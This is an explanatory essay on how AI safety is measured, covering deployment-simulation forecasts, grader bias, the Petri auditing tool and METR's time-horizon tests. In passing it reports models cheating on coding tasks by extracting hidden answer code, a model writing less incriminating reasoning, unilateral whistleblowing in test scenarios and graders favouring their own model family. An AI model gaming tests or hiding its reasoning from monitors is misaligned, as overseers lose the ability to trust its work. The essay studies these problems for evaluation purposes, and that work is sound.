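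Anyone can use public data to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. The resulting ranking was close to that of Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The forecasts may also be less accurate for other companies' models, because the error rates above come only from OpenAI's models and WildChat's users were all talking to ChatGPT.

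Outsiders can use the public version to make predictions, but they need the company to tell them whether the predictions came true, because the company holds the real conversations.

### Errors that the comparison can't reveal

The company's own check has a serious gap because the same graders produce both the forecasts and the "measured" rates after release. If a grader makes the same mistake both times, the mistake doesn't show up as a forecasting error.

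Suppose a model lies about its tools in 200 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches half of the lies. The forecast is 100, the rate after release is 100, and the forecast looks perfect, although both figures are half the truth. The general formula is:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same before and after release, its errors distort both rates in the same way and can make the forecasts look more accurate. A grader that wrongly flags 200 harmless replies in every 100,000, whichever model wrote them, will produce forecasts and outcomes that agree closely. Some of the 0.91 correlation could come from false alarms whose rate is steady for each behaviour but differs between behaviours.

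For a rare behaviour, nearly all the flags could be false alarms. The graders flagged 5.2 replies per 100,000 from GPT-5.4 for encouraging delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. Even if they wrongly flagged only 1 in 20,000 replies without this behaviour, they would produce about five false alarms per 100,000. OpenAI says it validated its graders, but cautions that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours and that its grader for fabricated facts is known to be less precise than others.

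OpenAI has found a grading mistake in its test on difficult prompts. According to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored lower on hate than GPT-5.4. When OpenAI investigated, it found that the score was lower because the grader had flagged translations of hateful text that users requested, which OpenAI's rules allow. A forecasting check wouldn't have found this mistake, because a grader that flags translations before release will flag them afterwards too.

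Missed cases may become a bigger problem. The grader flags a fabricated fact when the model presents something as true but its reasoning indicates otherwise. If a model stopped writing down its doubts, both the forecast and the later measurement of its fabrication rate would fall, even if it were no more honest. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so this risk is more than theoretical.

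The study doesn't compare its forecasts with harm that users reported. For example, the researchers counted replies that encouraged emotional reliance, but they didn't check whether more people said they had become dependent on ChatGPT when that count rose. Such a comparison would be difficult because all incident records are incomplete, but OpenAI has some of the data. It already collects conversations in which users flagged factual errors and uses them to test new models. It could check whether users flag more errors per 100,000 replies after it releases a model that it had forecast would fabricate facts more often. Users' flags would have different biases from the grader's.

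### Failures too rare to simulate

Some failures are so harmful that even one would matter, and a random sample is a poor way to find them. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. In a simulation of one million, the chance of seeing it at all is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, there is about a 10% chance that it will appear in a test of one million. Testing 10 million conversations would raise the chance to 63%, and it would take 30 million to reach 95%. Even then, the failure would probably appear only a few times, and the automated audit would have to notice it. OpenAI estimates that its experiments can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

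The same failure would soon happen to real people. If ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users and each has just one conversation a week, about 80 of them would experience it every week. The first evidence of such a failure may well be a complaint, provided that the people affected recognise what happened and somebody reads their reports.

Researchers could improve their odds of finding rare failures by sampling more heavily from risky conversations. If all the failures occur in 1% of conversations, perhaps those about weapons, and the failure rate within that group is 1 in 100,000, then a million replays from the group would contain about ten failures. A million replays from all conversations would contain an expected one-tenth of a failure. The researchers would then divide the group's rate by 100 to get the rate for all conversations. This only works if they know roughly which conversations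 contain the failures. It wouldn't help with a failure that a new tool introduces into conversations that used to be harmless, which is one reason OpenAI also uses adversarial tests.

### Why a published forecast is still worth having

GPT-5.5 passed 82.2% of OpenAI's difficult harassment prompts. That score measures only how the model did on those prompts, so nothing that happens after release can prove it wrong. OpenAI also published an estimate, based on simulated deployment, that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies would break its harassment rules. The main advantage of this method over a test score is that its estimate can be proved wrong after release. The forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards" as well as difficult tests.

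The failed forecast for calculator hacking shows why it helps to predict a specific rate. The researchers had committed to 1.7 per 100,000, so the gap between the forecast and the observed rate was obvious, and it led them to a fault in their software that may have been distorting other forecasts too. They might never have found the fault if they'd had only a pass rate.

But a forecast is only useful in this way if someone checks it against what happened, and OpenAI hasn't done a fair check of the forecasts it published for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. In July it said its simulation had changed too much for a fair comparison with the real rates. The harassment forecast fell from 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the new simulation found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so most of the apparent improvement seems to come from the change in measurement.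 OpenAI called the April estimates experimental and says it will prioritize such checks in future.

A company can reasonably improve its method between releases, but it should keep the old version running long enough to score the last forecasts it made. Otherwise the company can replace any forecast before the results arrive. For this reason, OpenAI's fifth step requires the same graders before and after release.

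In its July forecasts, OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more forbidden sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. The company used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.1) and didn't correct for testing many behaviours at once, so up to one in ten unchanged behaviours could appear to have changed.

No other laboratory appears to have published a replication, and outsiders can't do a full one without a company's private conversations. Anthropic is in a good position to try because its researchers have already run graders over 1.5 million Claude conversations to look for disempowerment. They could replay a sample of those conversations with the next Claude model, publish the expected rate, and grade real conversations again a month after release.

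## Does a machine grader remove the human grader's bias?

Most automated safety tests, including OpenAI's deployment simulation, use a machine grader to do the scoring. One reason is scale, since nobody could read 1.3 million conversations. Another is fairness, since a person who scores an AI system may want it to do well, especially if she works for the company that built it, while a machine grader has no salary or reputation at stake. How much fairer the machine could be depends on how much people's hopes distort their scores, which medical researchers have tried to measure.

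### What clinical trials show about hopeful assessors

In a clinical trial, someone has to judge whether each patient got better. A blinded assessor does this without knowing which treatment the patient had. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials, with 4,391 patients, that used both blinded and unblinded assessors for the same outcome. In a trial of fillers for facial folds, for example, an unblinded clinician examined the folds in person and three blinded evaluators judged photographs.

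On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of the experimental treatment by 36%. This figure compares odds ratios. The odds of failure are the failures divided by the successes, and the odds ratio is the odds in the treated group divided by the odds in the control group, so a lower ratio means a better treatment. Here is an invented trial of a new wound dressing:

| Assessor | Unhealed with new dressing | Unhealed with old dressing | Odds ratio |
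|---|---|---|---|
| Blinded | 15 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Unblinded | 10 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.44 |

The unblinded odds ratio is 37% lower, although the totals differ by only 5 patients in 200. Similarly, reclassifying about 3% of the patients in a typical real trial would have removed the bias. In the 12 trials with the necessary data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Most of their disagreements cancelled out, but the few that didn't were enough to produce the bias, so a high agreement rate does not rule out bias.

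The errors also made outcomes look better than they were, especially for patients who had received the new treatment. Unblinded assessors found 18% fewer failures than blinded ones in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups.

Eight years later, a larger study found no such effect. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2020) used 397 trials with subjective outcomes, comparing those with blinded assessors to similar ones with unblinded assessors. The odds ratios in the unblinded trials were on average 1.01 times those in the blinded ones, with a plausible range of 0.86 to 1.18. The earlier result corresponds to 0.64, with a range of 0.43 to 0.96.

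Both results can be right because they come from different comparisons. Hróbjartsson and colleagues compared two assessments of largely the same patients, so little except the blinding could explain the difference. Moustgaard and colleagues compared different trials, which also differ in other ways. They suggest, for instance, that trials run under everyday conditions may be less likely to use blinding and also less likely to show a large benefit. If unblinded assessors multiplied the odds ratio by 0.8 and everyday conditions multiplied it by 1.25, the two effects would cancel. However, Moustgaard and colleagues would expect most other design flaws to make the bias look larger, so this explanation is only a possibility.

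The 21 trials were also unusual, because most tested surgery or another procedure and most had outcomes that required a lot of judgement. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using 36% as a correction factor, because some assessors are neutral and others are strongly committed. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of both kinds of study, rates the evidence from comparisons within trials as moderate certainty and the evidence from comparisons between trials as low certainty. Observer bias is therefore probably real, but its size in any new setting is unknown. An employee who scores her own company's model resembles an unblinded assessor, and her error could be 36%, 5% or zero.

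### How a grader produces a label

A grader's prompt combines a transcript with a rubric in which people have defined the behaviour and what counts as a case of it. A cutoff may then turn the grader's score into a yes or a no, as in *DelusionEval*. Some graders instead pick the better of two replies. In either case, the length of a reply, its layout and any company name in it are also part of the prompt, and they can change the label even if the rubric doesn't mention them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, identifies order, length, style and a preference for related models as the biases that matter most for safety tests.

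### Order, length and style

Order can bias a grader only when the grader compares replies. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, measured this bias in both humans and machine graders. Human judges showed little preference for either position (−1.76), while Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured whichever reply came first (+4.74%). Both humans and machine graders preferred longer replies, but the machine graders' bias was stronger (17.3%, compared with 12.9% for humans).

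These results apply only partly to safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) had graders compare replies for safety and found that they could favour either the first or the second reply, and that length had minimal effect. A longer answer may seem more helpful, but there is no obvious reason for it to seem safer. Order bias is also fairly easy to correct, because researchers can run each comparison in both orders and discard the verdicts that change. Tests that score one reply at a time, such as *DelusionEval* and deployment simulation, avoid it.

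Style is a more serious problem for safety grading. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) took replies that people had already labelled as safe or unsafe and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, a news report or a story. The rewriting had almost no effect on human judgements, but several machine graders passed more unsafe replies when they were written as stories. LLaMA Guard, Meta's safety classifier, instead wrongly flagged six more of every 100 safe replies. Bullet points made all the machine graders slightly more accurate.

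Nobody in this experiment was trying to fool the graders, and ordinary models differ in style just as the rewritten replies did. If one company's chatbot tends to write in lists and another's in prose, a machine grader could give them different safety scores partly because of layout. Others can guess the direction of an unblinded doctor's bias from what she hopes to find, but it would be hard to guess that a machine grader is lenient towards stories without running an experiment like this one.

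### Grading its own relatives

A grader may also favour replies from its own model or from others by the same company. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimated this bias statistically and found that GPT and Claude graders tended to give higher scores to models from their own families. Llama and Mistral graders did not, and the small Llama 3 8B even marked its own answers down. *UDA* (2025) compared each grader's scores for its own answers with other graders' scores for the same answers, and the differences ranged from −38% to +90%.

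A grader that gives its own answers higher scores isn't necessarily biased, because those answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a grader's scores with separate "gold" judgements of quality and counts only the excess as favouritism. None of these three experiments concerned safety, where the stakes of favouritism are higher. A company that uses its own model to grade the next one has a conflict of interest even if no employee is involved in the scoring.

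*CAREBench* (2026), a test of risks to children, examines whether safety graders favour models from their own family. The three models on its grading panel are also among those it tests. The researchers recalculated each model's failure rate using a weighted panel, an equally weighted panel and each grader alone. If graders favoured their own families, each grader alone should have given its family a lower failure rate than it gave others. The two versions of the panel led to the same conclusions, which is reassuring, but the equally weighted one agreed only moderately with human annotators (a kappa of 0.50).

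A panel also reduces favouritism without removing it. Suppose a panel has graders from three companies, and each grader takes six percentage points off the failure rate of its own family. With equal weights, the measured failure rate falls by two points for each of those companies and stays the same for a fourth company. The ranking of the three would be fair, but the fourth company's model would look worse than it is compared with theirs.

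### Hiding the name

The obvious remedy, borrowed from medicine, is to hide which model wrote the reply, since labels affect graders. *BiasScope* (2026) describes how a grader rates identical text differently when the prompt calls it, for example, an expert's polished version. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels stating whose output a text is can bias graders in both directions. These experiments are the machine equivalent of the trials with two assessors, and they cost much less because a researcher can have a machine grade the same transcript with and without the label.

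Hiding the models' names doesn't always remove the favouritism. *UDA* summarises earlier research in which large models favoured their own answers when names were hidden and did so less when real names appeared, while small models showed the opposite pattern.

Graders may be able to identify their own writing even when they aren't told who wrote it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) had nine graders predict whether they had written each answer. On a ratio where 1 means no favouritism, the result was 1.88 for coding answers that they recognised as their own. The ratio for coding was still 1.48 among the most statistically familiar answers, which suggests that a preference for familiar text, whoever wrote it, doesn't fully explain the favouritism. For health questions, the equivalent ratio was only 1.03. Rewriting every reply in a neutral style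 might hide the author better, but the results from *Know Thy Judge* suggest that the rewriting could itself change the labels.

### MIT's test of graders against experts

People who build machine graders usually defend them by showing that the graders agree with human experts. MIT did this for its AI Incident Tracker in a pilot published in June 2026. The pilot used ten incidents from the AI Incident Database, seven from different areas of risk and three more from the most common areas.

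Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports separately, following the same instructions as the models. They classified each incident by the severity of ten types of harm, its risk level under the EU AI Act, its cause, its broad area of risk and a narrower subcategory. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on a label for each rating. Eight models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot AI, classified the same incidents, and MIT compared the models' answers with the labels the reviewers had agreed on.

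For ratings with a natural order, such as severity, MIT used quadratic weighted kappa. This treats a large disagreement as much worse than a small one, by squaring the distance between the two ratings, and then compares the result with chance:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference ÷ average squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers rate four incidents from 1 to 4:

| Incident | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Squared difference |
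|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

The average squared difference between the two reviewers' ratings is 0.75. Pairing each of A's ratings with each of B's, as if at random, gives an average of 2. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.75/2, or about 0.63. It is this high, even though the reviewers gave the same rating only once, because their ratings were always close.

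MIT's two reviewers had the same instructions and read the same reports, but their agreement score for the severity of harm was only 0.31. This means their disagreements were 69% as large as random pairing would have produced. They agreed more on the EU risk level, scoring 0.56. MIT attributes the disagreements to incomplete reports, differences in the reviewers' experience and categories that need judgement.

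The models did fairly well with the original instructions. Several matched or beat the reviewers' agreement on severity, cause and area of risk. The exception was the EU risk level, where four of the eight models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B) had a negative kappa, meaning their ratings were further from the consensus than random pairing would produce. Across the tests, 43% of the errors were too high and 57% too low, so the models didn't simply exaggerate risk.

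MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning, particularly where the models disagreed with the consensus, and propose five clarifications to the instructions. The team tested each one separately and then combined them. With the combined instructions, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement in all five classifications.

### Why matching the experts was weak evidence

The main problem is that MIT tested the instructions on the same ten incidents it used to revise them. A higher score could mean that the clarifications explain the EU's risk levels well, or only that they fit these ten cases.

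Trying several versions and keeping the best also makes a good score by luck more likely. If six sets of instructions each had a 50% chance of giving the consensus label for any incident, a particular set would have a 17% chance of getting at least seven of the ten right. The chance that at least one of the six did so would be 68% if their errors were independent. MIT's versions overlapped, so the chance of a lucky score was lower than this, but with ten incidents each additional match raises the exact-match score by ten percentage points.

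The comparison with humans was also uneven. MIT scored the reviewers against each other but scored the models against the reviewers' consensus, which is an easier standard. Suppose each of two reviewers is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. They will both be right 64% of the time and both be wrong 4% of the time, so they will agree 68% of the time. If their discussion always finds the right answer, a model that is also right 80% of the time will match the consensus 80% of the time. The model would appear to beat the human baseline by 12 points, even though it is only as accurate as each reviewer.

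A baseline of 0.31 is also low. A model that beats it is closer to the consensus than the reviewers were to each other, but it could still get many severity ratings wrong. Opus 4.6 may still be a good classifier, since it was already among the strongest with the original instructions, before anyone had fitted them to the sample. MIT plans a larger study and says it will hold back some human-reviewed incidents, which is the right way to check the revised instructions.

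### Consistent graders can be consistently wrong

MIT also ran each model three times on the same incidents. Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, at 94% on average across the five classifications, and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least, at 69%. Yet Haiku was one of the three models that most clearly beat the reviewers' agreement on severity, so consistency did not track accuracy in this small study.

A machine grader can repeat the same error every time, like a bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg heavy. MIT warns that language models sometimes keep their ratings within a narrow range. A grader that rated every incident 3 out of 5 would be consistent, but its ratings would be useless for telling incidents apart.

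Consistency can make an error more harmful. Suppose ten people each classify a tenth of an incident database, and each is typically one point too harsh or too lenient. If their errors are unrelated, the average score will typically be off by about a third of a point. If a single grader with the same one-point error classifies everything, the average will be off by the full point.

Human graders can also err in the same direction, as the unblinded assessors in the clinical trials mostly did because they had similar hopes. An error by a grader that rates every incident can be harmless if the question is only whether incidents became more severe from one year to the next, since a constant error cancels out. MIT plans to reclassify the whole database with its new model, which avoids mistaking a change of grader for a change in the incidents.

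But the error is often not constant. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that graders often judge the same content inconsistently in different languages, and do particularly badly in languages with little training data. A grader like this could misjudge incidents from the same countries every year. If those countries supplied a growing share of the reports, as Kosovo recently did for the AI Incident Database, the error would look like a trend.

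### Replacing one OpenAI grader with another

In OpenAI's ranking of 15 models, Sheahan and Carroll hid from the grader which model had written each reply. An OpenAI grader might still favour models related to it, so they checked for this by repeating the grading with o3, an older OpenAI model.

The ranking hardly changed between the two versions. The rank correlation was 0.971, models moved by about half a place on average, and only 5 of the 105 pairs of models swapped order. This is good evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on the quirks of one grader.

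The agreement between the two graders' rankings is poor evidence against favouritism towards OpenAI, because both graders were OpenAI models. If an OpenAI model and a competitor's model each misbehave in 3% of replies, and both graders overlook a third of the OpenAI model's faults but none of the competitor's, each grader will report 2% for OpenAI and 3% for the competitor. The rankings will agree, but both will wrongly put the OpenAI model ahead. *Play Favorites* found that GPT graders favour models from their own family, so this worry is more than theoretical.

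The similarity to the ranking from Anthropic's Petri is better evidence. Eleven models appear in both rankings, and 53 of the 55 possible pairs are in the same order. If OpenAI's grader strongly favoured OpenAI's models, the rankings should have differed more. But the two methods used different conversations, and Sheahan and Carroll had to infer some of the model names in the Petri results from release dates. A cleaner check would have machine graders from Anthropic and Google grade the same replies, and have people grade a sample without knowing which company's model wrote each reply.

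### What automation removes and what it copies

A machine grader doesn't get tired, so it applies the same rubric to the last of 100,000 transcripts as to the first. Its standards also don't drift as people's do when their training or colleagues change. A fixed grader with a fixed rubric would have avoided the jump in Instagram's nudity figure that Meta attributed to changes among its reviewers. This consistency lasts only as long as the researchers keep the same version of the model.

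Automation also makes blinding easy. Software can delete a model's name from every transcript in seconds, whereas a surgeon can't easily hide a scar from the person who assesses it. Deleting the name removes one way an employee's hopes could affect the scores, though a machine grader may still detect the style of a related model.

The remaining bias comes from people, because developers commonly choose graders, and adjust their instructions, according to how well the graders reproduce human labels. If both of MIT's reviewers had underrated psychological harm, for example, every model that rated it correctly would have lost points. The revision process would then have favoured instructions that reproduced the reviewers' mistake, which would have raised the final agreement score. Correcting a measured rate for a grader's errors has the same weakness, because someone has to estimate those errors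 from human labels.

The authors' hopes can also bias the rubric. In the invented wound trial, the unblinded assessor had to be too generous about five patients, but a rubric's author could get the same result with one sentence that counts a partly closed wound as healed. If the new dressing tends to leave wounds partly closed and the old one doesn't, even a grader that isn't told which dressing each patient had will score the new one higher.

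## Does the bias move into the design of the probe?

A probe is an automated test that gives a system chosen inputs and scores what it does. Before it runs, people have to settle more than the rubric. Its designers decide what to measure, which inputs to use, what counts as a failure and how to combine the results. Somebody has also paid for the probe and will decide whether to publish the results. Nobody can go easy on a favourite once the probe is running, but if any of these decisions favours a certain kind of model, the probe will favour that kind every time it runs.

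To see how much these decisions matter, researchers can change one at a time and check how much the score moves. They have done this with Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool.

### How Petri works

Petri uses three language models: an auditor, a target and a judge. A person starts the process by writing a "seed", usually a paragraph that describes a scenario. One seed asks the auditor to play a hospital patient who believes that a doctor is poisoning their drip. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes what happens next:

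1. The auditor invents the details. It writes the target's standing instructions, the user's messages and any tools the target can use.
2. The target replies. If it uses a tool, the auditor makes up the result.
3. The auditor continues the conversation, or rewinds it to an earlier point and tries something else.
4. The judge picks out quotations from the transcript, then scores it from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as deceiving the user or self-preservation.

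Because the auditor can rewind after a refusal, a bad score partly reflects the auditor's persistence. Rewinding helps show whether a model can be led to misbehave, but it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary users.

The 111 seeds and 36 dimensions in the first version of Petri came from Anthropic's researchers and fellows. Anthropic added 70 seeds in January 2026 and rewrote many of the old ones. It has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes the tool as "not primarily built to be a benchmark" and tells users to read transcripts themselves, but Anthropic and others also use the scores to compare models.

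### Choosing what to look for

Most safety tests check only for problems their designers already know about. Yu and colleagues put 170 of the 210 tests they reviewed (81%) in this group, and found only two that could reveal entirely unforeseen risks. Only 34% came with a statement of which risks they left out.

Petri is more flexible than a fixed list of prompts because the auditor improvises. But Anthropic says current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, so people still have to supply the ideas.

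Designers also have to decide which behaviour is bad. In some Petri scenarios, the target works for a company and discovers wrongdoing in its files. Anthropic thinks current models generally shouldn't report this to outsiders on their own initiative, because the models often misunderstand what they see. Its experiments give this view some support, since models sometimes tried to expose a company for dumping clean water into the ocean. Someone who cares more about corporate crime could still reasonably score the same behaviour as good. More audits wouldn't settle this dispute, because it is about values.

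Even when researchers agree on what to measure, a test can end up measuring something else while it is running. Anthropic wanted to know whether models would blow the whistle unprompted, but the auditor sometimes asked leading questions such as "Are there any authorities that should know?" A model that then contacted the authorities might only have been following the auditor's suggestion. Anthropic partly fixed this by giving the auditor clearer instructions.

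Outside researchers have tested whether Petri's scores respond to a real difference between models. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary models with copies whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed. On Petri's "concerning" dimension, a randomly chosen audit of an altered copy scored worse than a randomly chosen audit of the ordinary model more than 99% of the time, at least when the auditor and judge were capable enough. Some of the other dimensions failed the researchers' checks.

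This is good evidence that Petri can detect a large difference in safety. But a model that no longer refuses anything is an easy case, and one that lies skilfully would be harder to detect. Gautam and colleagues also stress that passing their checks doesn't show that a score reflects safety in real use.

### Choosing the inputs

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, measured how much Petri's scores depend on the material the auditor receives. One experiment tested whether the targets, coding agents with impossible tasks, would cheat with an unintended workaround, a form of reward hacking. The table gives the scores for one target, Grok 4.5. Each score is an average of 20 audits, and 10 is the worst score.

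| Material given to the auditor | GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor | Grok 4.5 as auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| A real codebase | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| The target's transcripts from a similar test | 6.1 | 9.1 |

The same model's scores ranged from 1.3 to 9.1. Giving the auditor transcripts along with a short summary of the test that had produced them raised the scores, but the summary alone raised them nearly as much. The auditor probably learned from the summary how to set up a tempting task, whereas the researchers had expected it to learn from the transcripts what this particular target tended to do. When the researchers switched to another team's scenarios for the same behaviour, the transcripts no longer raised the scores.

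The codebase may have lowered the scores by limiting what the auditor thought to try, or the target may simply cheat less when a task looks real. In the first case, the lower scores understate the problem, and in the second, they are the more accurate ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also had no human judges, so nobody checked whether people would have seen the same differences.

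If the purpose is to find failures, a high score is fine, since a better auditor should find more of them. Scores become misleading when someone compares them across different set-ups or treats them as rates. Even a comparison between two models within one set-up may not hold in another. When GPT-5.6 Sol tested for sycophancy without the codebase, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 5.7 and Grok 4.5 scored 3.4, so Grok looked clearly better. With the codebase, DeepSeek scored 4.1 and Grok 5.0. The second gap is small enough to be chance, but a buyer who saw only those results would have had no reason to prefer Grok. When Grok was the auditor, it scored much better than DeepSeek with or without the codebase.

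Gautam and colleagues found a similar problem in their own tool, SimpleAudit. A harsh judge tends to be harsh on every model, so comparing two models removes much of its effect. The auditor's effect doesn't cancel in the same way, because a weak auditor doesn't press the models hard enough to reveal their differences, while a very strong one pushes them all towards failure, so the safer models end up with nearly the same score.

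In version 2.0, Anthropic changed Petri's inputs to make it harder for models to recognise that they were being tested. It rewrote seeds so that chances to misbehave came later and were less obvious, and added a filter that makes the auditor redo unrealistic messages. Several models then took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for, but this may not have been an improvement. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains, based on transcripts, that some models had probably missed the chances to misbehave. The filter is now off by default, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation. Two teams that both report "Petri scores" may therefore have run quite different tests.

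Researchers who study YouTube's recommendations have a similar problem with inputs. They can send a scripted account to follow the recommendations and record what it sees, but the result depends on the rule someone wrote for what it clicks. An account that always picks the most partisan video will soon have a partisan history. Real users choose their own videos, but if a man watches a lot of partisan ones, the data don't show whether YouTube pushed him towards them or he wanted them anyway.

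*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) combined the two methods. Its bots copied the viewing histories of real users. Some bots then stopped copying and chose from YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules, and the study compared what they watched with what the real users went on to watch. In a hypothetical case where the user watched 50 partisan videos out of 100 and the bot watched 30, the user's own choices added 20.

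On average, the bots watched less partisan content than the users they had copied, and the gap was larger for users who watched a lot of it. Annenberg School for Communication's *The YouTube Algorithm Isn’t Radicalizing People* quotes Hosseinmardi attributing the gap to users' own preference for such content. An audit with artificial histories could not have measured this gap because it would have had no real users for comparison. But the researchers still chose the bots' clicking rules, and the conclusion covers only the period since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019. An average also can't rule out that the recommendations led some people to watch more partisan content.

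OpenAI's deployment simulation starts from real histories for much the same reason. Petri's auditor makes up its histories, which lets it test situations that haven't happened yet.

### Deciding what counts as a success

The scoring rule can matter even more than the inputs. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models' abilities, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated repeatedly, in one task by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

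METR could count the cheating in three ways:

| How METR counts a detected cheat | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The estimates differ so much because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. Suppose it falls by five percentage points each time the length doubles. If a new rule counts 20 failures in every 100 runs as successes, the horizon, which is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, doubles four times, for example from 10 hours to 160. Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated gives an especially uncertain estimate because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks.

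The choice also affects how the model compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The 270-hour figure is nearly seven working weeks.

METR's usual rule makes sense for someone who wants to know whether the model can do the work, because a stolen answer doesn't show that it can. A security team might care more about the cheating, since finding hidden code is also a skill, but 270 hours would be a poor measure of that skill. The rule also depends on METR catching the cheating. Any cases it missed would count as successes, so even 11.3 hours could be too high.

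METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied on other test results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI to conclude that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. If METR had published only the first figure, readers could have mistaken an unusable measurement for a fairly ordinary result.

### Combining the scores

A Petri score for a dimension is an average over all the seeds, including many that aren't designed to elicit the behaviour being scored. Suppose 20 of 181 seeds are designed to elicit deception, and a model deceives in half of them. Its deception rate is 10 in 181, or about 6%. If someone adds 20 more seeds of the same kind, the rate becomes 20 in 201, or about 10%, although the model hasn't changed. Anthropic calls the mix of seeds "largely arbitrary" and tells readers to compare models rather than rely on the absolute scores.

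But the mix of seeds can also change the ranking. Suppose model A fails 40% of deception seeds and 10% of misuse seeds, while model B fails 20% and 25%. If half the seeds concern deception and the rest misuse, A fails 25% overall and B 22.5%, so B looks safer. If only a quarter concern deception, A fails 17.5% and B about 24%, so A looks safer.

Gautam and colleagues compared two models, Borealis and Gemma 3, for use in Norwegian public services. At the largest size, Borealis scored six points better overall and had fewer critical failures (15.3% of scenarios, compared with 22.8%). In scenarios about language, however, it had more critical failures than Gemma. An agency that mainly wanted help with Norwegian text might choose differently from one that went by the average. They therefore recommend reporting all of these measures together. Petri lets users choose the dimensions and how to combine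 them, which suits exploration but means that anyone who needs a single score has to devise the formula.

Another option is to weight results by how often people make each kind of request. Yu and colleagues suggest:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests of that kind

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those about hate, a difference of 2.7 percentage points. Requests about hate were also nearly three times as common in WildChat, a public collection of chats. Multiplying the frequency of each kind of request by the share not refused gives about 1.1 unrefused requests per 100,000 for self-harm and 6.9 for hate, a sixfold difference. This estimate leaves out severity and assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as test prompts, which is doubtful because test prompts are often more blatant or more deceptive.

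Averages can also leave out transcripts that the judge refuses to rate. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), Claude Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of 893 Petri transcripts, mostly on weapons and hacking, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined only 9. The judges were rating the auditor's conduct, so these refusals didn't distort any model's safety score. Similar refusals would distort the scores if judges were rating the targets, because the missing transcripts would cover the most dangerous subjects. Surveys have the same problem when the people with the worst experiences don't answer. Slater and colleagues replaced their first judge, Claude Sonnet 5, because it refused so often. They also dropped part of their experiment on harmful requests because GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards stopped it from acting as the auditor.

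### Why ordinary chats and extreme scenarios give the same ranking

Petri's ranking of models closely matched the one that Sheahan and Carroll made from WildChat. This is surprising, because with so many arbitrary choices, two probes with very different designs should often disagree. Petri's seeds describe high-stakes situations, such as an AI that discovers its owners plan to change its goals. The WildChat prompts are everyday messages, and the grader was told to flag anything it considered misaligned, without a list of misbehaviours.

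For the eleven models in both rankings, the rank correlation is 0.973. The formula is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n³ − n)

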